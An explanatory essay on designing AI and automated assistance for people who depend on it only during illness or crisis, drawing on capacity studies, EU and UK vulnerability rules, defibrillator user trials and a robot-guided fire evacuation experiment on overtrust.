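# Designing AI assistance for people who depend on it only during illness, injury or crisis

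## Why people need AI help when they are least able to supervise it

People who are ill, injured or in crisis often get help from automated systems. Some are simple and have existed for decades, such as the defibrillators in railway stations. Others are chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that reply to text with text. Many of the people who need these systems have never used them before and may never use them again. This creates a design problem, because the usual protection against a machine's mistakes is a person watching it, and here that person may be the patient.

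In a hypothetical case, Ruth, a 52-year-old auditor whose job is to find other people's errors, has a fever and a bad pain in her back, just under the ribs. It is Sunday night, and she has taken some strong painkillers left over from a dental operation. She opens her insurer's health chatbot for the first time, and it asks her to rate the pain from one to ten. She types four because the painkillers have dulled it, and the chatbot recommends rest, fluids and a doctor's appointment later in the week. On an ordinary weekday Ruth would have noticed that the painkillers had lowered her score, but tonight she misses this and goes to sleep.

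### Temporary and intermittent dependence

Dependence on a system is temporary when it lasts for one limited period, such as a recovery or an emergency, and intermittent when it recurs, as in an illness that comes and goes. A person with multiple sclerosis might need to control a phone by voice for three weeks in spring and then not again until the following year.

Lifelong disability is a different situation, and so is daily use. Someone who has used a screen reader for twenty years is usually an expert on it. She knows which websites it garbles, and she set it up to suit herself. A commuter who drives with the same navigation app every morning learns which junction it always gets wrong. Practice has given both of them something to check the machine against. Ruth is a first-time user, meaning that she is using the system in earnest with no practice on it. The intermittent user sits somewhere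 in between, with a skill that has faded since the last episode and software that the manufacturer may have changed in the meantime. (She does have one advantage over Ruth, which is that she can make arrangements while she is well.)

Even people with long experience of illness may find it hard to say what help they need. *The ethics of using virtual assistants to help people in vulnerable positions* (Kraaijeveld, van Heijster and colleagues, 2025) analysed what 23 care recipients and 13 caregivers in Dutch focus groups thought of a planned chatbot for requesting care. The care recipients had conditions such as intellectual disability, autism or brain injury, and many had dealt with the care system for a long time. They still expected trouble telling the chatbot what they needed. One said that "formulating your request for help, is a request for help in itself". Professional caregivers added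 that people often ask about tax when their real problem is debt, and that this only emerges in conversation. The participants had not yet used the chatbot, so their opinions are limited evidence of how it would perform. But if people who know their own conditions well find it hard to word a request, someone who is feverish and new to being ill would probably find it hard too.

### What supervision takes

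Supervision means watching what a system does, noticing its errors and being able to correct or stop it. It requires at least attention, knowledge of the task, knowledge of the system, and the power to intervene. Acute illness can weaken all of these at once.

The most obvious thing people lose is attention. Pain and fear compete for it, and sedation removes it directly. Financial firms also serve customers who are ill, and *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lists how difficult circumstances affect people's decisions. People face more stress and time pressure, and they become preoccupied. The side effects or emotional toll of medical treatment can reduce their capacity to process information. Some become more reckless. The list draws on the FCA's consumer research but does not give the size of these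 effects, so it is better evidence that they occur than of how much they matter.

Illness mostly exposes gaps in people's knowledge of the task that were already there. Ruth needs some idea of the right answer to recognise a wrong one, and she knows about ledgers but not about kidneys. The FCA similarly observes that people going through something for the first time have nothing to compare it with and cannot see the wider implications. An informal caregiver in the Dutch focus groups asked of the chatbot's answers, "how do you know where it comes from and that it is right?"

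Even if Ruth knew about kidneys, she would not know whether this chatbot makes any allowance for painkillers. That takes knowledge of the system, which people get from practice or instructions, and somebody in a hurry at midnight has neither.

Illness or injury can also take away a person's power to intervene. A sedated patient cannot press a stop button. One participant in the study by Kraaijeveld and colleagues had aphasia, a loss of language that follows some brain injuries, and did not expect to be able to write a clear question. A stroke can cause the same difficulty within minutes, in someone who has had no time to find ways around it. The power to intervene also depends on having an alternative, since a person who rejects a chatbot's advice may still be stuck if nothing else is open at that hour.

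A made-up example shows why moderate losses matter. If a user catches a mistake only when all four conditions hold, and each holds nine times in ten independently of the others, the user catches about 66% of mistakes (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If illness cuts each figure to six in ten, the user catches about 13%. For a system that makes 50 mistakes in every 1,000 answers, about 17 get past the healthy user and about 44 get past the sick one, even though the system is equally reliable in both cases. The numbers are only illustrative, because the conditions are certainly not independent: one fever affects all four. Still, it seems right that more mistakes get past people when they are ill, so a trial with healthy, rested volunteers will tend to understate the harm that the same system does to patients.

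### Capacity and memory in acute illness

The best available measurements are of decision-making capacity, which is narrower than the ability to supervise. It is the ability to understand, retain and weigh information, and to communicate a choice, for a particular decision at a particular time. Legal tests vary by country, but clinicians assess roughly these abilities before accepting a patient's consent.

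*Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients* covered 195 people admitted to a hospital's general medical wards. Of these, 52 (26.7%) could not consent to treatment. Thirty-eight of the 52 were easy to identify because they were unconscious, could not communicate, or were too impaired to recall their own name or date of birth. The other 14 were identified only through a psychiatric assessment.

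Those 14 patients should worry a designer most, because they were among 157 who had passed the obvious checks. About one in eleven people who could give their name still could not make the decision in front of them. A chatbot that treated coherent replies as proof of capacity would have been wrong about them. The researchers found no link between capacity and age, sex, education or similar personal details, though with only 14 cases they could easily have missed one. The patients were 69 on average, but about three-quarters of the 157 had been living independently before admission.

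*Unpacking the 'black box of horrendousness'*, a study of why researchers find it so hard to run trials with adults who cannot consent, gives higher figures. It reports that up to half of patients in acute medical and psychiatric settings lack capacity, as do about 90% in critical care. Half is an upper limit, and settings and methods of assessment differ.

Many ill people can still decide for themselves. This includes many psychiatric patients, although people often assume that few of them have capacity. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 71% of psychiatric patients had capacity for decisions about treatment, though the studies varied greatly in design and results. A system that took over whenever its user was ill would therefore override many people who were able to choose, while one that always waited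 for instructions would fail those who were not. Designers have to plan for both kinds of user, often without knowing which one is present.

Supervising a machine also takes more than the capacity to consent, because a patient must notice a mistake that nobody has pointed out, not just follow a proposal that a clinician has just explained. Ruth could very likely have passed a capacity test on Sunday night, yet she missed the error. So the share of ward patients who could not reliably catch a machine's mistakes is probably well above 26.7%, though we can't tell from that figure how far above.

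Memory is a further difficulty, because people must retain information both to have capacity and to follow advice. The review *Patients' Memory for Medical Information* (Kessels, 2003) reported that patients immediately forget 40 to 80% of what health professionals tell them, and that almost half of what they do remember is incorrect. There is no obvious reason why they would remember a machine's spoken instructions better. A system that gives an anxious person six steps in a row relies on an ability that patients often lack even in an ordinary consultation.

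### Trust without practice

Ruth had never used her insurer's chatbot, but she already had expectations of it. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir's review *Trust in Automation* (2015) traces people's trust in machines to their general disposition, the situation, and what they have learned. People learn some of this before they use a system, from its reputation and their experience with similar products, and the rest by watching how it performs. Here it is enough to distinguish initial trust, which a person brings to the first encounter, from learned trust, which grows or shrinks with use.

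Learned trust requires feedback, and people who depend on AI only temporarily get very little of it. Ruth gets one answer, and she won't find out whether it was good until Tuesday or Wednesday, when the episode is over or has become much worse. Until then she relies almost entirely on initial trust, which can rest on things that have little to do with accuracy about back pain, such as the insurer's logo or a good recipe she once got from another chatbot.

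The danger is overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. Overtrust can be so strong that people follow a visibly faulty robot through a staged fire. People can also trust a system too little. Participants in the focus groups that Kraaijeveld and colleagues analysed were sceptical of the new chatbot partly because older ones had frustrated them, and someone that sceptical might well ignore a correct instruction to call an ambulance. A person with no alternative may also rely on advice they don't much trust.

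*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the system should make up for this by monitoring its user. According to the paper, AI agents that operate computers on a person's behalf are insensitive to that person's fatigue, stress or overload. In its opening example, an older adult misses a dose of medicine. A software agent can send another reminder and a robot can bring the pills, but neither action reveals whether the person forgot, is confused, has side effects or chose not to take the medicine. Each of these explanations calls for different help. The paper proposes an agent that builds a model of one person from long observation and uses it to choose suitable support.

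This may work for someone with a chronic illness, but it doesn't work for Ruth, at least not in that form, because the method depends on a user's history and she started using the system four minutes ago. A system for people who depend on it temporarily has to work reasonably well for new users.

### Vulnerability as a passing state

Regulators call people in Ruth's position "vulnerable", but they disagree about whom the term covers. The FCA guidance defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose circumstances leave them unusually exposed to harm, especially if a firm fails to take proper care. It treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk that includes every customer. Four things increase the risk: poor health, life events such as bereavement, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and low capability, for instance with numbers or digital tools. A period of heightened vulnerability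 can be short, such as during a hospital stay, the example the guidance gives.

The regulator's surveys show how quickly people's circumstances can change. In February 2020, 46% of UK adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability. By October, during the Covid-19 pandemic, 53% did. Under the guidance, these characteristics raise a person's risk of harm but don't make it certain. Its definition also treats the firm's conduct as part of the problem, which seems right, because whether Ruth comes to harm depends on both her fever and what her insurer built.

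One case in the guidance shows how badly institutions can handle a short illness. A man sought permission to run his partner's bank account until the partner recovered. He made several calls, repeating the story each time, and repeatedly had to prove that he was allowed to speak for his partner. The bank had no single point of contact for the arrangement, which both men expected to end soon. The guidance remains in place, and in July 2026 the FCA added only a note that some publications it refers to predate the Consumer Duty, the regulator's later rule on good outcomes for retail customers.

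The European Union's AI Act is narrower. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the exploitation has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two other bans to the article in July 2026 but left point (b) unchanged, so this wording is current.

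The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* suggest that a fever does not count as a vulnerability. They describe disability as a matter of long-term impairments, and Ruth, at 52, would have trouble claiming vulnerability because of her age. That leaves her social or economic situation. Here the Commission accepts that some passing circumstances, such as temporary unemployment, may qualify, but it excludes grievances and loneliness because anyone may experience them. The same reasoning would seem to exclude a kidney infection, though the Commission does not discuss acute illness at this point. The guidelines also do not settle the law. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

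Galli and Novelli object that the Act mostly treats vulnerability as a trait or state of certain people. In their view, it is present in every interaction between a human and an AI system and varies with the design. They would use the phrase "specific social situation" to bring this broader idea into Article 5(1)(b). The Act already links vulnerability to dependence elsewhere. An Oxford University Press blog article (2024) points to two of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text, about people who depend on public benefits and migrants who depend on the decisions of public authorities.

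Even the broadest reading of Article 5(1)(b) would probably not help Ruth, because it bans exploitation and her chatbot merely failed to ask about tablets. The European Commission similarly explains that an app disabled people cannot use is inaccessible but does not thereby exploit them. The ban would cover a chatbot that used a patient's panic to sell her expensive medicine, provided she belonged to a protected group. Even if she did not, a separate ban on manipulative techniques, in Article 5(1)(a), might cover it. Ordinary bad design for sick people has to be addressed by other rules and, above all, by designers.

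### Five questions to put to every case

If the user cannot be relied on to supervise the AI, the design has to include other safeguards. Five questions help designers identify them, and Ruth's chatbot does badly on most of these questions.

1. Who starts the help? Ruth did, by opening an app. A person who has fainted cannot, so a bystander or a sensor must.
2. What must the user do? Ruth had to describe her symptoms accurately in writing and judge the reply. Every such demand is a place where illness can cause a failure.
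3. Who else supervises? A dispatcher, nurse or relative who watches the system on the patient's behalf provides third-party supervision. Ruth had none.
4. What is the default action, meaning what the system does when the user gives no answer or instruction? Had Ruth fallen asleep halfway through, the chatbot would have waited for her next message, indefinitely.
5. How does the help end? It may stop because the person has recovered, or because of escalation, which means passing the case to a person or service able to do more, such as an ambulance. Ruth's help ended when she put down her phone, and nobody checked on her on Monday morning.

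## The public defibrillator, a machine built for untrained users

The automated external defibrillator (AED), the box on the wall in stations and airports, does much better on these questions than Ruth's chatbot. Its designers could not rely on the patient, who is unconscious, or on the user, a passer-by who has probably never opened the box before and has only minutes to make it work. *Racial and Geographic Disparities in Automated External Defibrillator Use During EMS Encounters* traces AEDs back to the early 1980s, when they were confined to clinical settings, and dates the rapid growth of public programmes to the 2000s. Manufacturers have therefore had a long time to simplify the device, and researchers have tested it with schoolchildren, medical students, teachers and truck drivers as users.

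### What the machine decides and what the rescuer decides

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. The person collapses, does not respond and stops breathing normally. Cell damage starts at 60 to 90 seconds, according to *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Pagnoni, Bolognesi and colleagues, 2026). Irreversible brain injury speeds up after about four minutes unless someone starts cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which means pressing hard and fast on the chest, with or without rescue breaths, to keep some blood moving.

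An electric shock helps only if the heart has certain kinds of electrical activity. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main chambers quiver instead of beating, and in rapid ventricular tachycardia they beat too fast to fill properly. A shock can interrupt either rhythm and let a normal one return, so doctors call both shockable. A flat line (asystole) is not shockable, and a patient with one needs chest compressions and an ambulance.

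Shockable rhythms also turn into flat lines over time. *Barriers and enablers to public access defibrillation* (Thies, Metelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 75% of people who have an arrest in public show a shockable rhythm in the first two minutes. *Quality of basic life support* (Müller, Poenicke and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier studies that put the figure at only 24 to 40% by the time an ambulance arrives. This is why AEDs are put where passers-by can reach them.

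A draft of *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025*, released for public comment (Smyth, van Goor and colleagues, 2025), gives roughly the following steps for using a public defibrillator.

1. The rescuer opens the lid. Some models switch on at this point, and others have a power button. A recorded voice begins to give instructions.
2. The rescuer bares the patient's chest and sticks on two adhesive pads where the pictures show. If a second person is there, that person keeps up the chest compressions.
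3. Everyone lets go of the patient while the AED reads the heart rhythm through the pads.
4. If the rhythm is shockable, the voice warns everyone to keep clear. The rescuer then presses a button to give the shock, or a fully automatic model gives it without a button press.
5. The rescuer restarts compressions at once, whether or not there was a shock. About two minutes later the voice calls for a pause, and the AED reads the rhythm again.

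In step 3, the machine reads the heart trace in place of a clinician. Philips (2017), one of the manufacturers, divides this job into checking that the pads have good contact, detecting interference in the signal, and classifying the rhythm. ZOLL's *Ecg analysis algorithm accuracy* describes software that measures features such as the rate and width of the heartbeats and the regularity of the peaks. It examines the trace in three-second segments and recommends a shock only when several of them look shockable.

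A rescuer cannot override an AED when it withholds a shock. Wayne State University's *Dr. Zalenski's work bolsters study published in NEJM showing improved survival rate* (2007) reports that the AEDs in a large American trial blocked the shock unless their software found a grossly abnormal rhythm. An excited bystander who attaches the pads to someone who has only fainted is therefore very unlikely to cause electrical harm.

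That leaves the rescuer with mostly physical work. Ruth had to turn her pain into a number, and her painkillers made that number unreliable. An AED takes its key measurement directly from the patient's chest, so neither the patient's confusion nor the rescuer's ignorance of hearts can distort it in the same way. The rescuer's hardest remaining judgement is recognising the cardiac arrest, because many patients keep gasping for a while and onlookers mistake this for normal breathing. Smyth and colleagues want bystanders to ring the emergency number for anyone who does not respond, and to let the dispatcher help them assess the breathing. The dispatcher then stays on speakerphone, which gives the rescuer some third-party supervision. Researchers have also built AI tools that help dispatchers recognise an arrest during the call.

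The AED's help ends when the patient recovers or an ambulance crew takes over. The draft guidelines now recommend offering psychological support to bystanders afterwards, and the 46 experts surveyed by Thies and colleagues agreed strongly that hospitals should receive the data the device records.

### Missed shocks and wrong shocks

Engineers use two numbers to describe how well an AED classifies heart rhythms. Sensitivity is the share of shockable rhythms for which it advises a shock. Specificity is the share of non-shockable rhythms for which it advises no shock.

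Suppose bystanders attach AEDs to 100 collapsed people, of whom 25 have a shockable rhythm. With a sensitivity of 90%, the devices will on average detect 22.5 of the 25 and miss 2.5. If the specificity is 95%, they will also advise 3.75 wrong shocks among the other 75 people, so one in seven advised shocks is a mistake. Raising the specificity to 99% cuts the wrong shocks to 0.75, or about one in 31. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular device.

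The result also depends on how fast bystanders respond. If they reach the same 100 people while 75 still have a shockable rhythm, the devices miss 7.5 of them, and wrong shocks fall to 1.25 at 95% specificity or 0.25 at 99%. Missed shocks then become the bigger problem, even with the same software.

The actual performance standard sets a separate threshold for each rhythm. It is based on recommendations the American Heart Association published in 1997, and a Philips user manual gives the figures. An AED should advise a shock in more than 90% of cases of ventricular fibrillation and more than 75% of cases of ventricular tachycardia. It should withhold the shock in more than 99% of normal rhythms and more than 95% of flat lines and other non-shockable rhythms. A single device therefore has to meet both specificity figures in the example, and the stricter one applies to people whose hearts are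 beating normally.

Devices can do better than this in testing. ZOLL reports a sensitivity of 97.38% for coarse fibrillation, the kind with large waves. Innolitics' *Philips HeartStart FR3 Defibrillator* lists 98.7% for the same rhythm and 100% specificity throughout, but only 78% sensitivity for ventricular tachycardia. These results come from stored recordings. The hard cases are fibrillation with very small waves, which closely resembles a flat line. According to eMedicine, setting the threshold low enough to detect it risks delivering shocks for flat lines and interference, and reported sensitivities for fibrillation range from 76 to 96%.

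The standard allows more missed shocks than wrong ones, which is probably sensible because a shock to a healthy person can kill. A patient whose shockable rhythm the AED misses still gets chest compressions and another reading about two minutes later. The delay does reduce the chance of survival, and Bang, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, cite a fall of 7 to 10% for every minute.

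### What first-time users manage

The best-known test of untrained users took place in Seattle in 1999. Gundry, Bardy and colleagues asked 15 sixth-graders and 22 ambulance professionals to use an AED in a mock cardiac arrest. The children needed about 90 seconds on average to give the shock, and the professionals about 67.

These children had some instruction before the test, although later writers, including Contemporary Pediatrics, call them untrained. They had not taken a course, but *AEDs (automated external defibrillators) found to be child friendly*, Clinica's trade report on the study, states that they received one minute of instruction. *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (Beckers, Fries and colleagues, 2005) also notes that they were instructed beforehand. The Seattle result is therefore good evidence of what a child can do after a minute's explanation,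 which a passer-by in a station does not get.

Beckers and colleagues tested 236 medical students in Aachen during their first weeks at university, giving them no explanation beforehand. Each student used a training AED on a manikin in a zipped jacket. They repeated the test a week later, after a 15-minute lecture on defibrillation that did not cover the specific device.

| | Before the lecture | After the lecture |
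|---|---|---|
| Mean time to shock | 81.2 seconds | 56.8 seconds |
| Range | 45–178 seconds | 35–95 seconds |
| Pads in the right place | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Shock given safely | 94.1% | 97% |

Without instruction, 226 of the 236 students gave a shock. The paper's conclusion that after the lecture everyone did so in under a minute is overstated, since the reported times ranged up to 95 seconds and three students gave no shock. The study also had no comparison group that skipped the lecture, so some of the improvement may come from having used the device once before. The students had an easier start than a real bystander, because the researchers told them that the patient was unconscious and not breathing and that the device in front of them might help.

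How well untrained people use an automated external defibrillator (AED) depends heavily on the model. In *Automated External Defibrillator Use by Untrained Bystanders*, Andre, Jorgenson and colleagues (2004) recruited 64 adults aged 35 to 55 with no experience of AEDs and assigned 16 to each of four models.

| Model | Pads on bare skin | Pads too close together | Shock given | Median time to shock |
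|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips HeartStart OnSite | 16 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 14 of 14 | 99 seconds |
| Zoll AED Plus | 8 of 16 | 1 of 9 | 7 of 16 | 210 seconds |
| Cardiac Science Powerheart | 9 of 16 | 0 of 13 | 12 of 16 | 132 seconds |
| Medtronic CRPlus | 16 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 14 of 14 | 93 seconds |

Nearly all the problems involved the pads. Five people who used the Zoll model stuck them on top of the manikin's clothes, and others never got the packet open. Three Powerheart users left the backing on a pad and still got the command to shock, because the backing had small holes. The researchers counted these as successes, though they doubted enough energy would have reached the heart. The Medtronic model was the fastest, but more than half of its users put the pads so close together that the current might have largely bypassed the heart.

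Philips paid for the study and employed three of its five authors, so the Philips model's good results deserve some caution, and the models tested date from 2003. But funding alone would not easily explain a gap between 44% and 100%, and all four manufacturers presumably believed their instructions were clear.

### Mistakes with bystanders and children

Bang and colleagues found that 85 of 90 South Korean college students (94.4%) failed to clear other people away before the shock. This result isn't directly comparable with the Aachen study, where 94.1% of first attempts were safe, because the Aachen students only had to keep clear of the manikin themselves. The Korean students had to make sure that nobody else was touching it, which many people forget to do even when nobody is.

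The danger to bystanders also seems fairly small. *Is external defibrillation an electric threat for bystanders?* (2009) found 29 reports of accidents in the medical literature, 15 of them during ordinary resuscitation. Tingling and minor burns were common, but the review found no report of defibrillating a patient causing an immediately life-threatening or permanently disabling injury to a rescuer or bystander. Minor accidents probably often go unreported, but a bystander who hesitates for a minute out of fear is likely to do more harm than one who fails to check that nobody is touching the patient.

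The Korean study mainly tested whether remote help makes a difference. One group worked alone, a second had a mock dispatcher on the phone, and a third had the dispatcher on a video call.

| | Alone | Phone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score out of 10 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Pad placement score out of 2 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1.97 |
| Time to switch on | 33 seconds | 18 seconds | 15 seconds |
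| Total time to shock | 84 seconds | 94 seconds | 107 seconds |

Video and phone guidance both got the AED switched on sooner but lengthened the total time to shock. Video added 23 seconds but made pad placement nearly perfect, which seems worth the delay because a shock through badly placed pads may not work. Phone guidance added about nine seconds and did not improve pad placement. A dispatcher who cannot see the patient is poorly equipped to supervise pad placement, and nine of the 90 participants mixed up the manikin's left and right.

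An AED is harder to use on a child, because it normally delivers an adult dose of energy and the rescuer should switch it to a lower one for a child under eight. In *Impact of different methods to activate the pediatric mode*, Hansen, Løfgren and colleagues (2022) gave 90 Danish adults, mostly teachers and student teachers, a manikin the size of a one-year-old and told them to use the child mode. On one model the user had to swap the pads, and none of 30 people did so, even though the child pads were in view. Another model needed a special key, which two people used. The third had a button marked for children, and 18 people pressed it.

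The key was visible on the front of the AED, but neither the voice prompts nor the pictures included it. The pictures also showed where to put pads on an adult. Most participants copied them, and on such a small chest the pads overlapped in 65 of the 76 cases that the researchers could assess. So people mostly did what the device showed them, even when it was wrong for the patient. Hansen and colleagues suggest a short spoken prompt telling the rescuer to press a coloured button for a child under eight. The prompt would also add a few seconds to every adult's rescue, unless the designers save that time elsewhere.

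### Who should press the button

Most AEDs are semi-automatic, so the rescuer has to press a button to give the shock. On the Aachen device, an alarm sounded until someone pressed the button. A fully automatic AED gives the shock by itself after a warning. If the rescuer freezes, the patient gets a shock only from a fully automatic model.

Critics worry that a fully automatic AED, which delivers the shock without a button press, might shock someone who is still touching the patient. *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers* (2008) tested this on 176 laypeople by having a bystander hold the manikin's upper arm. Among the 150 analysable cases, both rescuer and bystander were clear at the moment of the shock in only 34% of those with the fully automatic model and 18% of those with the semi-automatic one. The paper suggests that the automatic model's extra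 warnings helped, and that people with a button to press paid less attention to the bystander.

The Aachen results are a little less favourable. On their first attempt, students took 85 seconds with the automatic version and 78 with the semi-automatic one, and a programmed delay explains only three seconds of the difference. In the second test, the voice confused three students using the automatic version. They looked for a shock button, evidently expecting one, and switched the device off. A designer who removes a task from the user also has to make it obvious that the task is gone, perhaps by leaving out anything else that looks like a button.

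I would not draw strong conclusions from either experiment, because neither shows how often real rescuers freeze instead of pressing the shock button, and fully automatic AEDs are meant for the rescuers who do.

### The cost of a long instruction

Rescuers usually don't press on the chest while the recorded voice is talking. Müller and colleagues measured this by having a resuscitation instructor use eight public AEDs on a manikin, following each prompt exactly and waiting for the voice to finish before acting. The instructor began compressions after 25 seconds without an AED and after 50 to 148 seconds with one, depending on the model. The share of time without compressions rose from 26% to between 37% and 72%.

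The instructor then repeated the test, starting each action as early as possible instead of waiting for the voice prompts. The share of time without compressions fell to between 32 and 41%, and most of the differences between models disappeared. A first-time user lacks the experience to work around a device's slow prompts in this way. A shock cannot help a patient with a flat line, so the delay interrupts compressions for no benefit, and Müller and colleagues warn that it may increase deaths.

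Schäfer, Witwer and colleagues (2022), in *Einfluss verschiedener automatisierter externer Defibrillatoren auf die Hands-off-Intervalle von Ersthelfern*, found much the same with real beginners in Innsbruck. They analysed 70 attempts by first-semester medical students on four defibrillator models. The spoken instructions up to the second rhythm reading lasted from 39 to 71 seconds, and every model had at least one passage longer than ten seconds. No model kept the pause around the shock below the recommended ten seconds. One took 12 seconds after the shock to explain the ratio of compressions to breaths and when to stop.

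Yet the students asked for more instructions, for instance on where to put their hands. Listening to these would delay the compressions the patient needs. Two of their other suggestions would take almost no time: replacing "shock advised" with "deliver shock now", which tells the rescuer what to do, and adding a metronome to set the pace of compressions. A designer could also have the rescuer start compressions first and hear the more detailed instructions while continuing them.

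### From manikins to real emergencies

The strongest evidence from real emergencies is the Public-Access Defibrillation Trial of 2004, which trained volunteers in places such as shops either in CPR alone or in CPR and AED use. Pagnoni and colleagues report 30 survivors from 128 arrests (23%) in the AED group and 15 from 107 (14%) in the CPR-only group. The AED group had twice as many survivors, though the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.07 to 3.77. The trial recorded no inappropriate shocks, according to the *Indian Society of Electrocardiology Position Statement on Improving CPR Awareness*. But its volunteers had training, so the trial does not show how well untrained people would do.

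Some reported survival rates are even higher. In Las Vegas casinos, 74% of patients survived if they got a shock within three minutes of a witnessed collapse, compared with 49% if it came later. Thies and colleagues cite survival of 53% when laypeople gave the shock and 23% when on-duty first responders did. Survival was higher with laypeople because they were already there and because people who collapse in front of others in a public place have better chances anyway, not because laypeople are better at defibrillation.

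An analysis of Japan's national data adjusts for some of these differences. *National AED registries and coordinated AED systems as a system-level intervention* covers 43,762 people who had ventricular fibrillation and collapsed in front of a bystander. Of those who received a public-access shock, 38.5% were alive a month later in good neurological condition, compared with 18.2% of the rest. After adjustment, the odds of that outcome were still about twice as high for those who received a public-access shock. The data are observational, but the result is consistent with the trial's.

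Few patients get this help. In Japan, the share of these patients who received a public-access shock rose from 1.1% in 2005 to 16.5% in 2013. *The use of drone-delivered Automated External Defibrillators in the emergency response* (2025) puts the share across all cardiac arrests outside hospital lower, at roughly 5 to 10%. Pagnoni and colleagues found in 2026 that overall survival remains below 10% in most places.

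In a simulation the AED lies next to the manikin, but in a real emergency somebody has to know that it exists, find it and bring it back. The drone study cites a review in which only 5 to 22% of people knew where their nearest AED was, and 3 to 25% of arrests happened within 100 metres of a public one. Most arrests happen at home, and the 2004 trial had only two survivors in residential buildings. Even when an AED is close, people often don't fetch it.

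An AED's instructions can't help if nobody can reach the device or its battery is flat. The review *Cardiac Arrest* reports that only 19% of AEDs in one study were accessible around the clock, and that French researchers suspected 60% of the devices they examined would not work immediately, mostly because of poor maintenance.

Fear, including fear of hurting the patient, also keeps people away, and designers can address this before anyone opens the lid. Smyth and colleagues recommend unlocked cabinets and signs stating that no training is needed. The experts consulted by Thies and colleagues still strongly agreed that communities should get training. The user studies support both positions, since most beginners can give a shock without training, but training makes people faster.

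## Following a faulty robot guide in a staged fire

First-time users of a defibrillator mostly do what it shows them, even when its pictures are wrong for the patient, but they have no particular reason to doubt the device. In 2016, a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported on people who had reason to doubt a robot because they had just watched it fail at a simple job. The same robot then pointed to a way out when the building seemed to be on fire.

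Evacuation robots are experimental, but the idea is sensible. People often stay put when a fire alarm sounds, and according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* they sometimes pass a nearby emergency exit to reach the entrance they know. Signs and announcements cannot easily adapt to a particular fire. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) cites announcements in the World Trade Center in 2001 that told people to return to their desks. A robot could in principle learn where the danger is and send people another way.

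### The smoke, the robot and the two exits

Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and three colleagues described the experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). The main part had 26 participants, and smaller follow-ups brought the total to 42, most of them college students. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the recruits were not told about a fire beforehand. They were told that they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and take a comprehension test, and that the researchers would also be testing how well the robot guided people to a room.

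The robot had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. It led 13 participants straight to the conference room. With the other 13, it went into the wrong room and circled there before going to the right one. While each participant read behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm.

When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had its red lights on and was pointing with two white arms to an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs. The researchers recorded which way each person went.

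All 26 people followed the robot. Robinette had expected people to ignore a robot that had just guided them badly. But only 13 people in this part of the study had seen it do badly, and although all 13 followed it, that result is statistically compatible with up to a quarter of people in general refusing to.

### A broken robot and a dark room

The follow-up experiments tested what would stop people from following the robot. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the participant it had broken down. Computerworld reported that all five people who saw this still followed the robot when the alarm went off. Wagner's talk slides, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, list another five participants who met an immobilised robot.

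For the last six participants, the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way. Gizmodo reports that two of them squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) combine these results in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*. Of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail in some way, 27 (93%) "followed or stood by" it. That total slightly overstates how many followed the robot, because it includes the two people who only stood next to it in the smoke.

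### Whether this was overtrust

In the main experiment the robot pointed to a real exit, so anyone who followed it would have got out. The claim that participants trusted the robot too much therefore depends on what they had seen earlier, or on the dark-room condition, which had only six participants.

Following the robot may have been a sensible guess. The smoke was in the hallway through which the participants had arrived, the robot was labelled as being for emergencies, and its getting lost on the way to a meeting room was only weak evidence that it would be wrong about the fire exit. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 30% chance that fire has blocked the way she came in. She would have put the robot's chance of being wrong about the exit at 10%, but after watching it go in circles she puts it at 20%. Although she trusts it less, its exit is still the safer choice by her own estimates.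 This reasoning doesn't apply to the dark room, where the participants could see for themselves that something was wrong.

Disbelief in the fire is harder to rule out as an explanation. According to Wagner's slides, participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. Some dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Wagner and colleagues reply that people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic. But because nearly everyone followed it, comparing these two groups reveals little about whether realism affected their choice.

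The participants may also have been obeying the experimenters. They had agreed to follow this robot for $10, and The Christian Science Monitor reports that the researchers considered politeness and a wish to complete the experiment as explanations. The two people who waited beside the robot in the smoke seem like volunteers waiting for instructions. But Wagner and colleagues cite a study by Booth and others in which a robot asked students, who didn't know they were in an experiment, to let it into a locked dormitory. Fifteen people considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. So people defer to robots outside the laboratory too, although politeness could also explain what happened at the dormitory.

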